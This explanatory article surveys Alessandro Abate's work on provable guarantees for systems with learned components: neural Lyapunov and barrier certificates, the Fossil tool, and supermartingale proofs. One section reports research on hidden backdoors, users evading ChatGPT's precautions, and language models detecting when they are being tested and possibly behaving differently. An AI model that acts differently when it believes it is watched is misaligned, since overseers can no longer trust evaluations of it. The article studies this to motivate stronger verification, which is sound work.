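# Alessandro Abate on provable guarantees as a route to AI safety

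## What is Abate's position, and what is the argument against relying on tests alone?

Alessandro Abate is a computer scientist and control engineer who works on mathematical proofs that machines will behave as required. His work combines control theory and formal verification. Control theory is the study of how to steer a system that changes over time, such as an aircraft or a power grid, by measuring its state and adjusting an input. Formal verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving that a program or machine meets a written requirement, whereas the ordinary practice is to test it. Much of Abate's research extends these proofs to systems in which a trained component, usually a neural network, makes some of the decisions.

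Abate studied at Padua and took his doctorate at Berkeley, then worked at Stanford, at the research institute SRI International and at Delft before moving to Oxford, according to the biography in TU Wien Informatics' *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification of Complex Systems* (2026). He leads the Oxford Control and Verification group (OXCAV), which gives its field as "safe AI and assured autonomy". Cambridge elected him Professor of Control Engineering with effect from 6 April 2026 (Cambridge University Reporter, *Vacancies, appointments, etc*, 2026), but his Oxford college expects him to stay until the end of 2027 (St Hugh's College, *St Hugh's Fellow elected to the Professorship of Control Engineering*, 2026). The AI Office, the European Commission body that helps enforce the EU's AI Act, appointed him its Lead Scientific Adviser. The Commission also lists him on its scientific panel of AI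 experts, which held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents of loss of control of models.

Abate has published little opinion, so his views on AI safety have to be drawn from one short statement, a handful of talk abstracts and some remarks on his appointments. The fullest argument under his name is in a position paper with 16 co-authors.

### The basic concepts, with a heating controller

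Suppose a heating controller in a small office reads the temperature every ten minutes, turning the heater on if the reading is below 20 °C and off otherwise.

A *specification* is a requirement on a system's behaviour over time, written in mathematics or formal logic. For the office it could be that every reading, for ever, lies between 18 and 22 °C. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings change. Suppose that in ten minutes the room loses 5% of the difference between the indoor temperature T and the outdoor temperature E, that the heater adds 2 degrees when it is on, and that E stays between 0 and 10 °C. The next reading is then

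T′ = 0.95 T + 0.05 E + 2u,

where u is 1 with the heater on and 0 with it off.

The *verifier* is the procedure that checks whether the system meets its specification relative to the world model. Here, a few lines of arithmetic are enough. Suppose the present reading is between 18 and 22. If it is below 20, the heater is on, and the next reading is at least 0.95 × 18 + 2 = 19.1 and at most 0.95 × 20 + 0.5 + 2 = 21.5. If it is 20 or more, the heater is off, and the next reading is at least 0.95 × 20 = 19 and at most 0.95 × 22 + 0.5 = 21.4. Either way the room stays inside the band, so the same reasoning applies to every later reading. The conclusion is a *guarantee*, a proved statement that a specification holds, always or with at least a stated probability, relative to a world model. This one covers every sequence of outdoor temperatures in the range, including sequences that no trial week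 would produce.

If someone opens a window, the loss rises from 5% to 20% of the difference. With a reading of 20 °C, the heater off and 0 °C outside, the next reading is 16 °C. The model left out the window, so the proof doesn't cover this case, even though it contains no mistake.

Much of the technical work is deciding what a model should leave open. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) is about cyber-physical systems, which are physical processes governed by digital components. The office is a very small example. Abate distinguishes ignorance that more measurement could reduce (the exact heat loss of the walls), randomness that no measurement will remove (the weather), and inputs that some agent chooses. AI modules usually enter such a model as black boxes, known only by their inputs and outputs. If a neural network replaces the 20-degree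 rule, the arithmetic above no longer works, because nobody can list the network's cases by hand. Abate proposes having a computer search for the proof, often with the help of a second neural network.

### What Abate has said himself

Abate comes closest to stating a personal creed in two undated answers on the Future of Life Institute's page *Alessandro Abate*. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asks why he cares about "existential safety", the prevention of catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently cripple it. He writes that his background in formal verification makes him aware of how much safety assurance matters in aeronautics, space and critical infrastructure, and that recent developments in AI raise the same need, particularly where machines interact with people. Researchers already study the problem for single agents, such as self-driving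 cars. He expects it to matter more for systems of several agents, especially when they include humans.

Abate is guarded about existential risk. He calls thinking about it now "admittedly perhaps draconian", by which he seems to mean extreme, but says engineers and computer scientists ought to be aware that the development and reach of AI could escalate.

This modest argument by analogy supports the view that AI in dangerous settings needs the kind of assurance that aircraft get. It does not show that the assurance has to be a proof, and aviation itself relies heavily on tests. Abate does not claim in the statement that testing is inadequate.

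The vocabulary in Abate's talk abstracts changed over time. In the University of Edinburgh abstract for *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019), he described a way to train an agent by trial and reward to satisfy a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". The method turns the requirement into a finite-state machine and uses the machine's structure to shape the agent's rewards. He stated that he had a convergence guarantee for systems with finitely many states, but only experimental evidence for continuous ones.

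By 2022, in WhiteMech's *Certified learning, or learning for verification?*, Abate was arguing that formal methods can supply certificates to learning algorithms and that learning can help formal verification. He motivated this by the trade-off companies must make between access to rich data and a demand for safety. He made the same two-way argument in Talks.cam's *Sound Control Synthesis with Logics and Data* (2023). None of these three abstracts contains the phrase "Safe AI". It appears in the University of Edinburgh's *Logic meets Learning* (2025), where Abate names it as an application of his methods and the biography describes OXCAV as broadly concerned with it. The University of Oxford's *Professor Alessandro Abate*, a page that presents him as an expert for the media, now lists "Safe AI" first among his fields.

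His newest remarks go further in the same direction. In the University of Cambridge's *Alessandro Abate appointed to the Professorship of Control Engineering*, he said "These are exciting times to work on AI Safety" and added that he wants to engage with questions of uptake and governance as well as scientific ones. But he also repeated his 2022 sentence about data and safety nearly word for word, adding generative models alongside the data. And the abstract of his January 2026 lecture in Vienna, on the same family of proofs, does not mention AI safety. The label seems to have changed much more than the method, and Abate seems to regard AI agents as the next and hardest kind of system to which control engineers should apply that method.

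### The definition of a guaranteed safe system

The position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), has 17 authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. David Dalrymple led the drafting with Joar Skalse, an Oxford researcher who has written several papers with Abate. The note on contributions lists Abate as a "contributing" author, below the leads and a middle group of "core" authors. He signed on to the position, but there is no sign that he framed it. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), Dalrymple has since moved from the formal-verification agenda toward a different one, though he still considers verified artifacts essential.

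Dalrymple and colleagues call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by a world model, a specification and a verifier, subject to three conditions:

- The specification encodes how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier delivers a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
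- The world model covers every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, errs toward allowing too many possibilities.

An appendix puts this in symbols. The policy π is the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions, and m is the world model. The specification ψ assigns each pair a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. In the office example, ψ could be the probability that the temperature stays in its band all winter. The system qualifies if the verifier's result lies in a permissible set, say from 0.999 to 1. The world model may return a set of probability distributions instead of just one, so that its builders can express uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

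The third condition is the hardest to meet, and the heating proof does not meet it. The obvious fix is to let the heat loss in the model take any value from 5% to 20% at each step. The verifier then finds the case of a cold day with an open window and rejects the controller. The owner needs either a stronger heater with adjustable output or a looser specification. The framework should work this way, with the omission in the model showing up as a failed verification before the controller is used.

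"Guarantee" can also refer to different levels of assurance. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. The low grades are tests, from improvised ones to randomised suites. The middle grades are automated searches for inputs that break the system, some of which would cover every possible input if they ran forever. Grade 8 adds a figure for how much remains uncovered after a finite time, grade 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure (one that the true probability never exceeds), and grade 10 is a proof short enough for people to read. They want 8 or above. Abate's own research seems to aim mostly at grade 9, since he insists on soundness, which means that a method never gives a false guarantee.

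### Four ways a test can mislead

AI developers check a new model mainly by testing it and by red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this finds real faults, which developers can then fix, but they object to what follows when the testers find nothing.

Testers may have missed something. OpenAI and its testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. In the extreme case, an attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who does not know the trigger. The backdoor is the better argument. The ChatGPT episode shows that a large test programme failed, but a proof was not available either, because nobody had a formal specification of the precautions that users evaded.

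Adversaries make the problem worse because they search for inputs that cause failures, and they may well be better at finding them than the tester was. Tests cover only a sample of inputs, so a low failure rate on typical inputs gives little assurance against an attacker who needs only one failure and can choose where to look. A proof that covers all inputs also covers any the attacker chooses.

Any empirical evaluation also depends on the test inputs resembling those the system will receive in real use. Over a long period the two become less alike, and Dalrymple and colleagues add that powerful AI would itself create unprecedented situations.

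The last worry is that a system might detect that it is being tested and behave well because of it. In 2024 this was mostly a theoretical concern. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) have since measured how well models can detect tests, in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. A score of 0.89 means roughly that, given a random transcript of each kind, the model rated the evaluation as more test-like 89% of the time. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. The measurement is somewhat noisy, since the identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript accounted for about 11% of the variance in how test-like the judging models found it.

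Li and colleagues measured what models can tell when asked. The evidence on whether models act on that knowledge is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several results. Hua and colleagues showed that it is possible by training a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. This last case most weakens tests as evidence, because the evaluator declined when it could not rule out misbehaviour, without needing to catch any.

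Seventeen people make this case jointly, and Abate does not argue it in his single-author paper of 2025, which presents proofs as a way to analyse cyber-physical systems and makes no case against testing. His method may imply something similar. A learner guesses from a finite set of samples, and a verifier then checks the guess over the entire domain, which would be pointless if the samples were enough to show that the guess was right. But this is an inference from how the method works, and in the same paper he welcomes newer work that replaces the verifier with statistical guarantees drawn from the samples.

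### A million miles without a failure

As an example of what testing can achieve, Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles with no intervention from its test driver, its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles in the same operating conditions. This claim is stronger than the arithmetic supports.

Suppose failures strike independently at a constant rate of λ per million miles. The chance of a clean million is then e^(−λ). For a car that really does fail once per million miles, this is e^(−1), or about 37%, so such a car would pass the test more than a third of the time. To state an upper bound with 95% confidence, one looks for the rate at which a clean run would be only a 5% fluke:

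e^(−λ) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln 20 ≈ 3.0.

A million miles without a failure therefore supports a 95% upper bound of about three failures per million miles. Confidence that the rate is below one per million is only about 63%. Lowering the 95% bound to one would take three million clean miles, and a single failure during the original million would raise the bound to about 4.7. The testing required is inversely proportional to the target failure rate, so 95% confidence in fewer than one failure per billion uses requires three billion clean trials.

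Even the bound of three holds only if conditions stay the same. Suppose the test took place entirely on dry roads, 1% of later driving is in snow, and the car fails once every thousand miles in snow. A million miles of real use would then include 10,000 miles of snow and about ten failures, over three times the bound. Testing for a hundred million more dry miles would tighten the bound without revealing the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues give a subtler example, in which human drivers get used to self-driving cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, so the cars themselves change the conditions they were tested in.

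A defender of testing could fairly reply that the bound of three per million is statistically valid when use matches the test, and that nobody had to model traffic, define harm in formal logic or look inside the neural network to get it. A proof also depends on conditions staying as described, as the open window showed. Dalrymple and colleagues more or less accept this last point, writing that any strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the real world and that a world model makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to challenge, and engineers can monitor them while the system runs and switch to a backup when one fails. That is an advantage, though a careful tester could also write down the test conditions and watch for departures from them.

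The reply is much weaker if an attacker chooses the inputs or the system behaves differently under test. The mismatch is then no accident, and it will remain however many miles the car drives. The argument against relying on tests alone rests mostly on these two cases. The second matters far more for advanced AI than for a heating controller or a car, but there is still no firm evidence that today's models routinely change their behaviour under test.

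Dalrymple and colleagues also see a role for testing. They ask for a positive safety case with quantified guarantees, built from "either or both empirical and theoretical arguments". They describe ways to get more out of tests, among them adversarial testing, simulations with randomised conditions, and fault trees, which combine the failure rates of parts. For example, two redundant sensors that each fail at most once in a thousand uses will fail together at most once in a million, provided the failures are independent. They expect a model-based approach to become necessary as the stakes rise, starting at about the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which covers systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. At every level they recommend a portfolio that includes less demanding evaluations alongside the ambitious proofs. Abate's post in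 Brussels fits that recommendation, since the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* lists testing and model evaluation among the work he will support.

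## How is a proof about a system with learned parts found and checked?

The heating controller's proof relied on the easily spotted fact that the temperature stays inside the band once it gets there. For harder systems, a computer has to search for the argument. Abate calls the result a "neural proof" and divides it into two parts. A *proof rule* is a list of conditions on a function of the system's state, chosen so that the specification must hold if some function meets them. A *certificate* is a function that meets them, and a *neural certificate* is one represented by a trained neural network.

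Mathematicians work out a proof rule once for a whole class of systems, but each new system needs its own certificate. Abate presents certificates partly as a way to avoid formal abstraction, the main alternative, which replaces the system with a simpler, usually finite model that can become too large to handle.

### Two proof rules

A *Lyapunov function* proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a resting state x*. The rule, as Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025), in *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*, state it, asks for a smooth function V with these properties:

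- V(x*) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in the domain.
- V falls along every path, except at x* itself.

Abate compares V to stored energy. A path that starts inside a contour of V lying wholly within the domain stays inside, because V falls along the path and would have to rise for the path to cross the contour. V cannot fall below zero, and it cannot level off at a positive value c, because at states where V is between c and its starting value, it falls at no less than some fixed positive rate and would pass c in finite time. So V tends to zero, and since x* is the only state where V is zero, the path approaches x*.

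This shows that some region around x* is safe to start from, but it does not identify that region. If an engineer wants to cover a particular set of starting states, the rule needs the extra condition that the whole set lies inside a contour within which the other conditions hold.

A *barrier certificate* proves safety, meaning that the system never enters a set of unsafe states. If time moves in steps and f(x) is the state that follows x, the rule asks for a function B such that:

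- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ 0, then B(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The system starts with B at or below zero, and no step can take B above zero. B is positive in every unsafe state, so the system never reaches one. The earlier heating proof works the same way, with B(T) = (T − 18)(T − 22), which is at or below zero exactly when the temperature T is from 18 to 22.

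The last condition must also cover the initial states. Abate's lecture slides impose it only outside the initial and unsafe sets, which would miss a system that jumps straight from an initial state to an unsafe one. In continuous time there are no jumps, so B can change from negative to positive along a path only by passing through zero. Edwards and colleagues therefore need to check only that B is falling wherever it equals zero.

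### The search loop

To find a certificate, Abate uses counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method that Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced for writing computer programs automatically. It alternates between a learner, which produces a candidate, and a verifier, which tries to refute it:

1. Sample a finite number of states from the domain.
2. Train a neural network on a loss that is high wherever the candidate breaks a condition of the proof rule.
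3. Ask an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers can be satisfied, for any state in the whole domain that breaks a condition.
4. If there is one, add it to the samples and train again. If there is none, the candidate is a certificate and the proof is complete.

Suppose a system's state is a single number x and the next state is always 0.5x. The state starts in [−1, 1] and is unsafe when |x| ≥ 2. Suppose the learner draws −0.5 and 0.8 as initial samples and 2.2 and 3 as unsafe ones. A simple loss adds up B(x) over initial samples where B(x) > 0, −B(x) over unsafe samples where B(x) < 0, and B(0.5x) over samples where B(x) ≤ 0 but B(0.5x) > 0. The candidate B(x) = x − 1.5 has zero loss on these four samples, so training on them doesn't change it.

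The solver receives the negated conditions and searches for an x such that |x| ≤ 1 and B(x) > 0, or |x| ≥ 2 and B(x) ≤ 0, or B(x) ≤ 0 and B(0.5x) > 0. The state x = −2 qualifies, since it is unsafe and B(−2) = −3.5. This counterexample shows that the candidate is wrong, but it is no evidence that the system is unsafe. Adding −2 to the samples raises the loss to 3.5, so training has to produce a different candidate.

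Suppose it finds B(x) = x² − 2, which is a neural network with one neuron that squares its input. At initial states x² ≤ 1, so B ≤ −1. At unsafe states x² ≥ 4, so B ≥ 2. If B(x) ≤ 0, then x² ≤ 2, so B(0.5x) = 0.25x² − 2 ≤ −1.5. The solver finds no counterexample, so the system stays safe forever from every initial state.

The solver works on the formula itself, much as the heating proof handled whole ranges of temperatures at once, because there are infinitely many states to cover. Edwards and colleagues use two main solvers, Z3 for polynomials and dReal for formulas that also contain functions such as sines and exponentials. A trained network is a formula whose constants are its weights, so the solver can handle the certificate and any neural controller along with the physics. It cannot handle a component known only by its inputs and outputs, because it needs the component's formula.

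A single counterexample gives the learner little information. Fossil, the software in which Abate's group implements the loop, therefore adds random points around the counterexample and follows the slope of the function from there toward worse violations.

### Why a bad guess does no harm, and why the search may never end

The learner is unreliable because it is trained on finitely many states, and training may stop at a poor solution or fit the samples by luck. These failures can't produce a false guarantee, because the proof rests entirely on the final check, which covers the whole domain. If the solver is sound, meaning that it never misses a counterexample, any candidate that passes is a certificate, however it was found. In *Neural certificates*, Giacobbe (2025), who helped develop the first version of Fossil, also builds on the fact that checking a certificate is much simpler than finding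 one.

The solver and the world model still have to be trusted. Fossil rounds the network's coefficients before the check to make it easier to solve, so the proof is about the rounded function. When dReal checks a Lyapunov function, Fossil leaves out a tiny region around the resting state to avoid numerical trouble. Strictly, this proves only that the system gets very close to the resting state, which is probably enough for most engineering purposes.

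The method is not complete, meaning it can fail to find a proof even when the specification holds. A run that ends without a certificate therefore supports no conclusion about the system. The specification may be false and no certificate exist, or one may exist that training keeps missing. dReal can also return spurious counterexamples, which are states that come close to breaking a condition but don't, so the loop may repeatedly reject a valid candidate.

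The chosen network may also be unable to represent any certificate. Suppose the learner in the example above could use only straight lines. B(0) would then be the average of B(−2) and B(2), so it would be positive whenever both of them are, but the rule requires B(0) to be at or below zero. The solver would produce counterexamples forever, even though the system is safe.

In *Fossil 2.0*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) introduce their tool with an example in which the suggested network seems unable to represent a valid proof. A point (x, y) moves so that x changes at the rate y − x³ and y at the rate −x, which makes it spiral slowly into the origin. They suggest a network of five squaring neurons, which can represent only functions of the form V = ax² + 2bxy + cy². The rule printed in the paper requires V to decrease everywhere except at the origin. Where x = 0, V changes at the rate 2by²,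 so b must be negative. Where y = 0, it changes at the rate −2bx² − 2ax⁴, which is positive near the origin if b is negative. No choice of a, b and c therefore satisfies the rule, and the run could succeed only if the program checks something weaker. Adding a fourth-degree term is enough, since V = x² + y² − 0.5xy³ meets every condition on the disc of radius 1. Somebody has to choose the shape of the network, and a failed search doesn't show whether that choice was poor or the specification was false.

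### Training a controller together with its certificate

So far the system's behaviour was fixed, but often the engineer also wants a controller, a rule that chooses an input u from the current state. Suppose the next state is 2x + u, with the same initial and unsafe states as before. Without an input, the state doubles at each step and soon becomes unsafe. With the controller u = −0.5x, the next state is 1.5x. A state that starts at 1 then moves to 1.5 and 2.25, which is unsafe, so no certificate can exist and the engineer needs a different controller. With u = −1.5x, the next state is 0.5x, and x² − 2 is a certificate again.

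Fossil trains two networks at once, one for the controller and one for the certificate. The condition on how the certificate changes over time depends on the controller, because the controller affects where the system goes next. When this condition is violated, Fossil therefore corrects both networks. The solver then checks the certificate for the system with that controller.

Many control engineers instead look for a function which shows that a suitable input exists at every state, and work out the inputs afterwards. Edwards and colleagues avoid this because solvers are bad at checking whether every state has a suitable input. Their approach fixes the controller before the check, so the solver only has to check the states. They do not guarantee that the controller is good in other respects, such as using little energy.

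For tasks that involve reaching a target, Edwards and colleagues added a term to the shared loss to reward the controller for moving the system toward the origin, where the target usually is. Over 60 runs on six problems, this raised the success rate from 80% to about 97% and cut the mean time of successful runs from 10.6 to 7.1 seconds.

One example in the 2023 paper is a pendulum with friction that must be balanced upright. The specification requires that, from any starting values between −2 and 2, the angle and angular velocity stay between −3 and 3, get within 0.1 of zero and from then on remain within 0.2 of it. Fossil found a controller and a pair of certificates in 50 seconds. However, the model is easier to control than a real pendulum, because one of its two inputs changes the angle directly, which a motor could not do.

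### What Fossil has managed

Edwards and colleagues tested Fossil 2.0 on 26 problems, 25 of which appear in their table of results. Sixteen of the 25 have two state variables, eight have three, and one has eight. The certificate networks are tiny by modern AI standards, with at most 16 neurons in any layer. Training starts from random weights and samples, so they ran each problem ten times with different seeds. They counted a run as a failure if it reached a limit of 25 rounds, or 100 for the specifications that need two functions.

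| Success rate over ten runs | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17 |
| 90% | 5 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 70% | 1 |
| 50% | 1 |

The problem with a 50% success rate required a proof that every path from two separate starting regions converges. Its dynamics have no polynomial Lyapunov function that works everywhere, so a harder shape of network was necessary. The success rate was 70% on the safety problem with eight variables, where successful runs averaged 52 seconds. The gains over the first version of Fossil were largest for barrier certificates. On one of these problems, the success rate rose from 50% to 100% and the mean time fell from 102 to 14 seconds.

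These are good results for small systems. A success rate below 100% is less worrying here than it would be for a controller, because a failed run wastes time but never produces a false proof. The engineer can then try another seed.

Checking a certificate can take much longer than training the network that produces it. On a region-of-attraction problem with three variables, a successful Fossil run took 39 seconds on average, of which training took 0.03 seconds and the solver took nearly all the rest. Training took longer than checking on the eight-variable problem, but that network used only linear neurons, so the certificate was a linear function, about the simplest formula a solver could receive. That result is therefore little evidence of how Fossil would handle a complicated certificate in eight dimensions.

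In a journal article also called *Fossil 2.0*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2026) say that the solver limits scale, and they report results in up to eight dimensions. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, illustrate the difficulty with a simple method that checks a grid of points. With ten points per variable, two variables need 100 points and eight need 100 million. SMT solvers are more sophisticated than a grid check, but they also slow down badly as variables are added. Fossil handles only deterministic systems. Random systems need other certificates, such as supermartingales, whose expected next value is never higher than the current one.

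### Logic in place of hand-tuned rewards

All of this requires a specification in mathematics or formal logic. Abate argues for one in his slides with the slogan "rewards are NOT enough", which is aimed at the usual practice in reinforcement learning, where a designer describes a task by assigning numbers to outcomes and the agent learns to maximize the total.

Suppose a robot has to reach a charging point without crossing a flower bed. The designer wants to forbid entering the bed but has to express this rule in points, so the robot gets 10 points for arriving and loses 1 for each step and 5 for entering the bed. If the way through the bed takes 2 steps and the way around takes 8, going through earns 10 − 2 − 5 = 3 points and going around earns 10 − 8 = 2, so the robot learns to go through. A penalty above 6 would make it go around in this garden, but a garden with a longer detour would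 need a higher penalty.

In temporal logic the task is "stay out of the bed until you reach the charging point", and saving steps cannot make up for breaking it. Abate would keep rewards as a training signal, but his 2019 method derives them from the formula. The slogan concerns how to state a task and is separate from the argument about testing, because an engineer could test a robot against a logical formula or prove that its expected reward exceeds some figure.

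The formula can still be wrong. Fossil supports seven kinds of specification, which combine requirements to arrive somewhere, avoid something and remain somewhere. The robot's task is what Edwards and colleagues call "reach while avoid", which they point out requires nothing of the system after it arrives. A robot with a valid certificate for this task could reach the charging point and then drive back through the flowers. To rule that out, the designer has to use a specification that also requires the robot to remain at the charging point.

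## What does a probabilistic guarantee promise?

Fossil's certificates prove that a requirement holds on every path the model allows, which is often too much to ask of a random system. If gusts of wind can push the garden robot sideways, some paths may cross the flower bed whatever the controller does, and the most anyone can prove is that such paths are unlikely. A "probabilistic guarantee" for this robot could be any of the following:

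- With probability one, the robot eventually reaches the charging point.
- Under a given model of the wind, the robot reaches the charging point without entering the bed with probability at least 0.99.
- An engineer drew 1,000 runs at random and none failed, so with 99% confidence the chance that a new run fails is below 0.5%.

The figure of 0.99 is calculated from the wind model, so it is only as accurate as that model. The figure of 0.5% needs no model, but it comes with a second probability because the 1,000 runs may have gone unusually well by chance. An engineer who repeated the whole exercise many times would state a false bound at most 1% of the time. Abate has worked on all three kinds of statement.

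### Calculating a probability on a finite model

Abate's work on probabilities under a known model goes back to papers from 2006 and 2008 with Maria Prandini, John Lygeros and Shankar Sastry. The papers are about *probabilistic reachability*, the problem of calculating how likely a random system is to enter a given set of states.

Suppose random draughts occasionally push the heated office out of its band of 18 to 22 °C. The model gives the chance that the next reading stays in the band. The chance for two readings is the average of this one-reading chance over the possible next readings, counting those outside the band as failures. Repeating this step, working backward from the last reading, gives the probability for any fixed number of readings. But the calculation needs a value for every possible temperature, and there are infinitely many.

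A formal abstraction makes the number of possible temperatures finite. It can divide the band into 2,000 cells, each 0.002 degrees wide, and treat every temperature in a cell as the one at the centre. If this changes the probability of any event at the next reading by at most 0.001, the finite model's answer over ten readings is off by at most 0.01, because at worst the errors add up. If the model gives 0.97, the true probability is between 0.96 and 0.98.

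Abate describes two ways to account for the error in a proof. The engineer can tighten the specification, proving a probability of at least 0.96 for the finite model to establish at least 0.95 for the room. Existing programs such as PRISM and Storm can check this. The engineer can also include the error in the finite model by giving each transition a range of probabilities instead of one number. Smaller cells reduce the error but enlarge the model. In this simple version, the error also grows with the number of readings, so the method gives no useful bound for unlimited time.

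### Halting with probability one

Supermartingale certificates avoid the finite model and can cover unlimited time. In Abate's example, while x is positive, a short program subtracts one from x with probability 0.75 and otherwise leaves x unchanged. The function V(x) = x is never negative, and it falls by 0.75 per step in expectation until the program halts. Starting from x = 3, the program therefore takes 3/0.75 = 4 steps on average. If it had any positive chance of running forever, that average would be infinite, so it halts with probability one.

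This is slightly weaker than "always". The program could leave x unchanged forever, although that path has probability zero. The guarantee also sets no deadline, and about one run in 2,400 from x = 3 is still going after ten steps.

*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2024) extended this kind of proof to every property that linear temporal logic can express. The basic requirement in its rule has the form "either A happens only finitely often, or B happens infinitely often". For the robot, A could be a low battery and B a visit to the charger. The certificate is a quantity that can't go below zero. It must fall by at least a fixed amount, on average, whenever A happens without B. It may rise by a limited amount when B happens, and on average it must not rise at any other time. So if the robot's battery runs low infinitely often,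 the robot must also visit the charger infinitely often.

They tried the method on 11 small benchmarks, including random walks and the temperature of a room, and it took 0.09 to 29 seconds on each. The fastest was a problem where they supplied part of the proof by hand. In one of the slowest, the solver had to find a heater controller as well as the proof. Adding a fixed safety override and supplying the region it protects cut the time from 28.6 to 4.6 seconds.

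All of these are probability-one results, and one of them shows how much such a result can depend on the model. The task is to eventually bring a room within 3 degrees of 295 K and keep it there forever, despite a random disturbance of plus or minus 0.1 degrees at each step. With the controller the solver found, the room settles around 294.5 K, and the worst possible sequence of disturbances moves it by about 2.4 degrees, so it stays in the band. If the disturbances instead follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, very large ones occasionally occur, the room leaves the band infinitely often, and the probability of meeting the specification drops from one to zero. In practice almost nothing has changed, because a settled room would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the band during the next million steps. The result depends on whether the disturbances have a strict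 limit, which would be very hard to establish by measurement.

Two papers propose ways to make these certificates easier to find. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) reports that relaxing the requirement that the function never be negative makes the search succeed substantially more often. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) draw on reinforcement learning, where agents commonly estimate a *value function*, the total future reward they can expect from each state, with later rewards counting for less.

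Suppose the agent in the program above earns 1 per step once x reaches zero, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%. The values at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 8.71, 7.59 and 6.61. Subtracting them from 10 gives 0, 1.29, 2.41 and 3.39. These differences fall by at least 0.73 per step in expectation until the program halts, so they form a certificate. Abate and colleagues prove that suitable rewards produce a certificate this way whenever the policy meets the specification with probability one and certain average waiting times have a common limit. In their experiments, they used small grid worlds and solved for the values exactly, so the results don't yet show that approximate values learned by a large network would pass the check.

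### From an average to a numerical bound

Many systems fail with some positive probability, so the engineer needs an upper bound on that probability. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 can provide one. An example is the wealth of a gambler who has £1 in a casino that offers no credit and no favourable bets. The gambler stops on reaching £100, which happens with probability q. Expected final wealth is at least £100q, because the other outcomes contribute zero or more, and it can't exceed the original £1. So q is at most 1%. A single £1 bet at fair odds of 99 to 1 achieves exactly 1%, so no better general bound exists. The ban on credit is essential, because a gambler with unlimited credit who bets £1 at a time on a fair coin reaches £100 with probability one.

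Dividing everything by 100 turns this into a proof rule for safety, which Harold Kushner published in 1965. The rule uses a region and a non-negative function that never rises in expectation inside the region and is at least 1 outside it. If the function starts at 0.01, the probability that the system ever leaves the region is at most 1%.

*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) combines this rule with probability-one proofs. Suppose the requirement holds with probability one as long as the system stays in a region, and the system stays there forever with probability at least p. Then the requirement holds with probability at least p. The true probability can be higher, because paths that leave the region may also satisfy the requirement.

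Their main example in effect changes the program so that x rises by one with probability 0.51 and falls by one with probability 0.49. From x = 10 it reaches zero and halts with probability (49/51)^10, or about 0.670, so no proof can show that it halts with probability one. In the region where x is between 0 and 50, the distance to the top, 50 − x, falls by 0.02 per step in expectation, so the program must eventually halt or reach 50. The chance that it reaches 50 first is about 0.38, which gives a lower bound of 0.62 on the probability of halting. Moving the top of the region to 100 raises the bound to 0.66, and moving the top to 200 raises the bound to 0.6702.

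Their completeness theorem shows that this always works in principle. For any margin, however small, some region gives a bound within that margin of the true probability. If the system has finitely many states, some region gives the exact value. The theorem covers requirements that do not depend on any finite initial part of the path. "Reach the charger once" does depend on the initial part, because the only visit may come early. The remedy is to give the model a flag that switches on at the first visit and stays on. The requirement then becomes "the flag is on infinitely often", and similar additions handle the rest of temporal logic.

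The theorem guarantees that a region exists, but someone still has to find it, along with the functions. In the experiments the solver searched for polynomials, and higher degrees gave tighter bounds but took longer. These are the results of Abate and colleagues for the program above:

| Degree of polynomial | Proved range for the probability | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.380 to 0.671 | 8.6 |
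| 3 | 0.545 to 0.671 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 0.601 to 0.671 | 24.0 |
| 5 | 0.621 to 0.671 | 88.2 |

The upper end is accurate throughout because they let the solver use an exponential function there, and the true answer is exponential. Nobody would know which kind of function to suggest for an unfamiliar system, so the lower end is probably the better guide to what the method can do. They say their certificate is the first to give probability bounds for this whole class of specifications. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) contains the same claim and came out a month later, so two groups seem to have reached the result independently.

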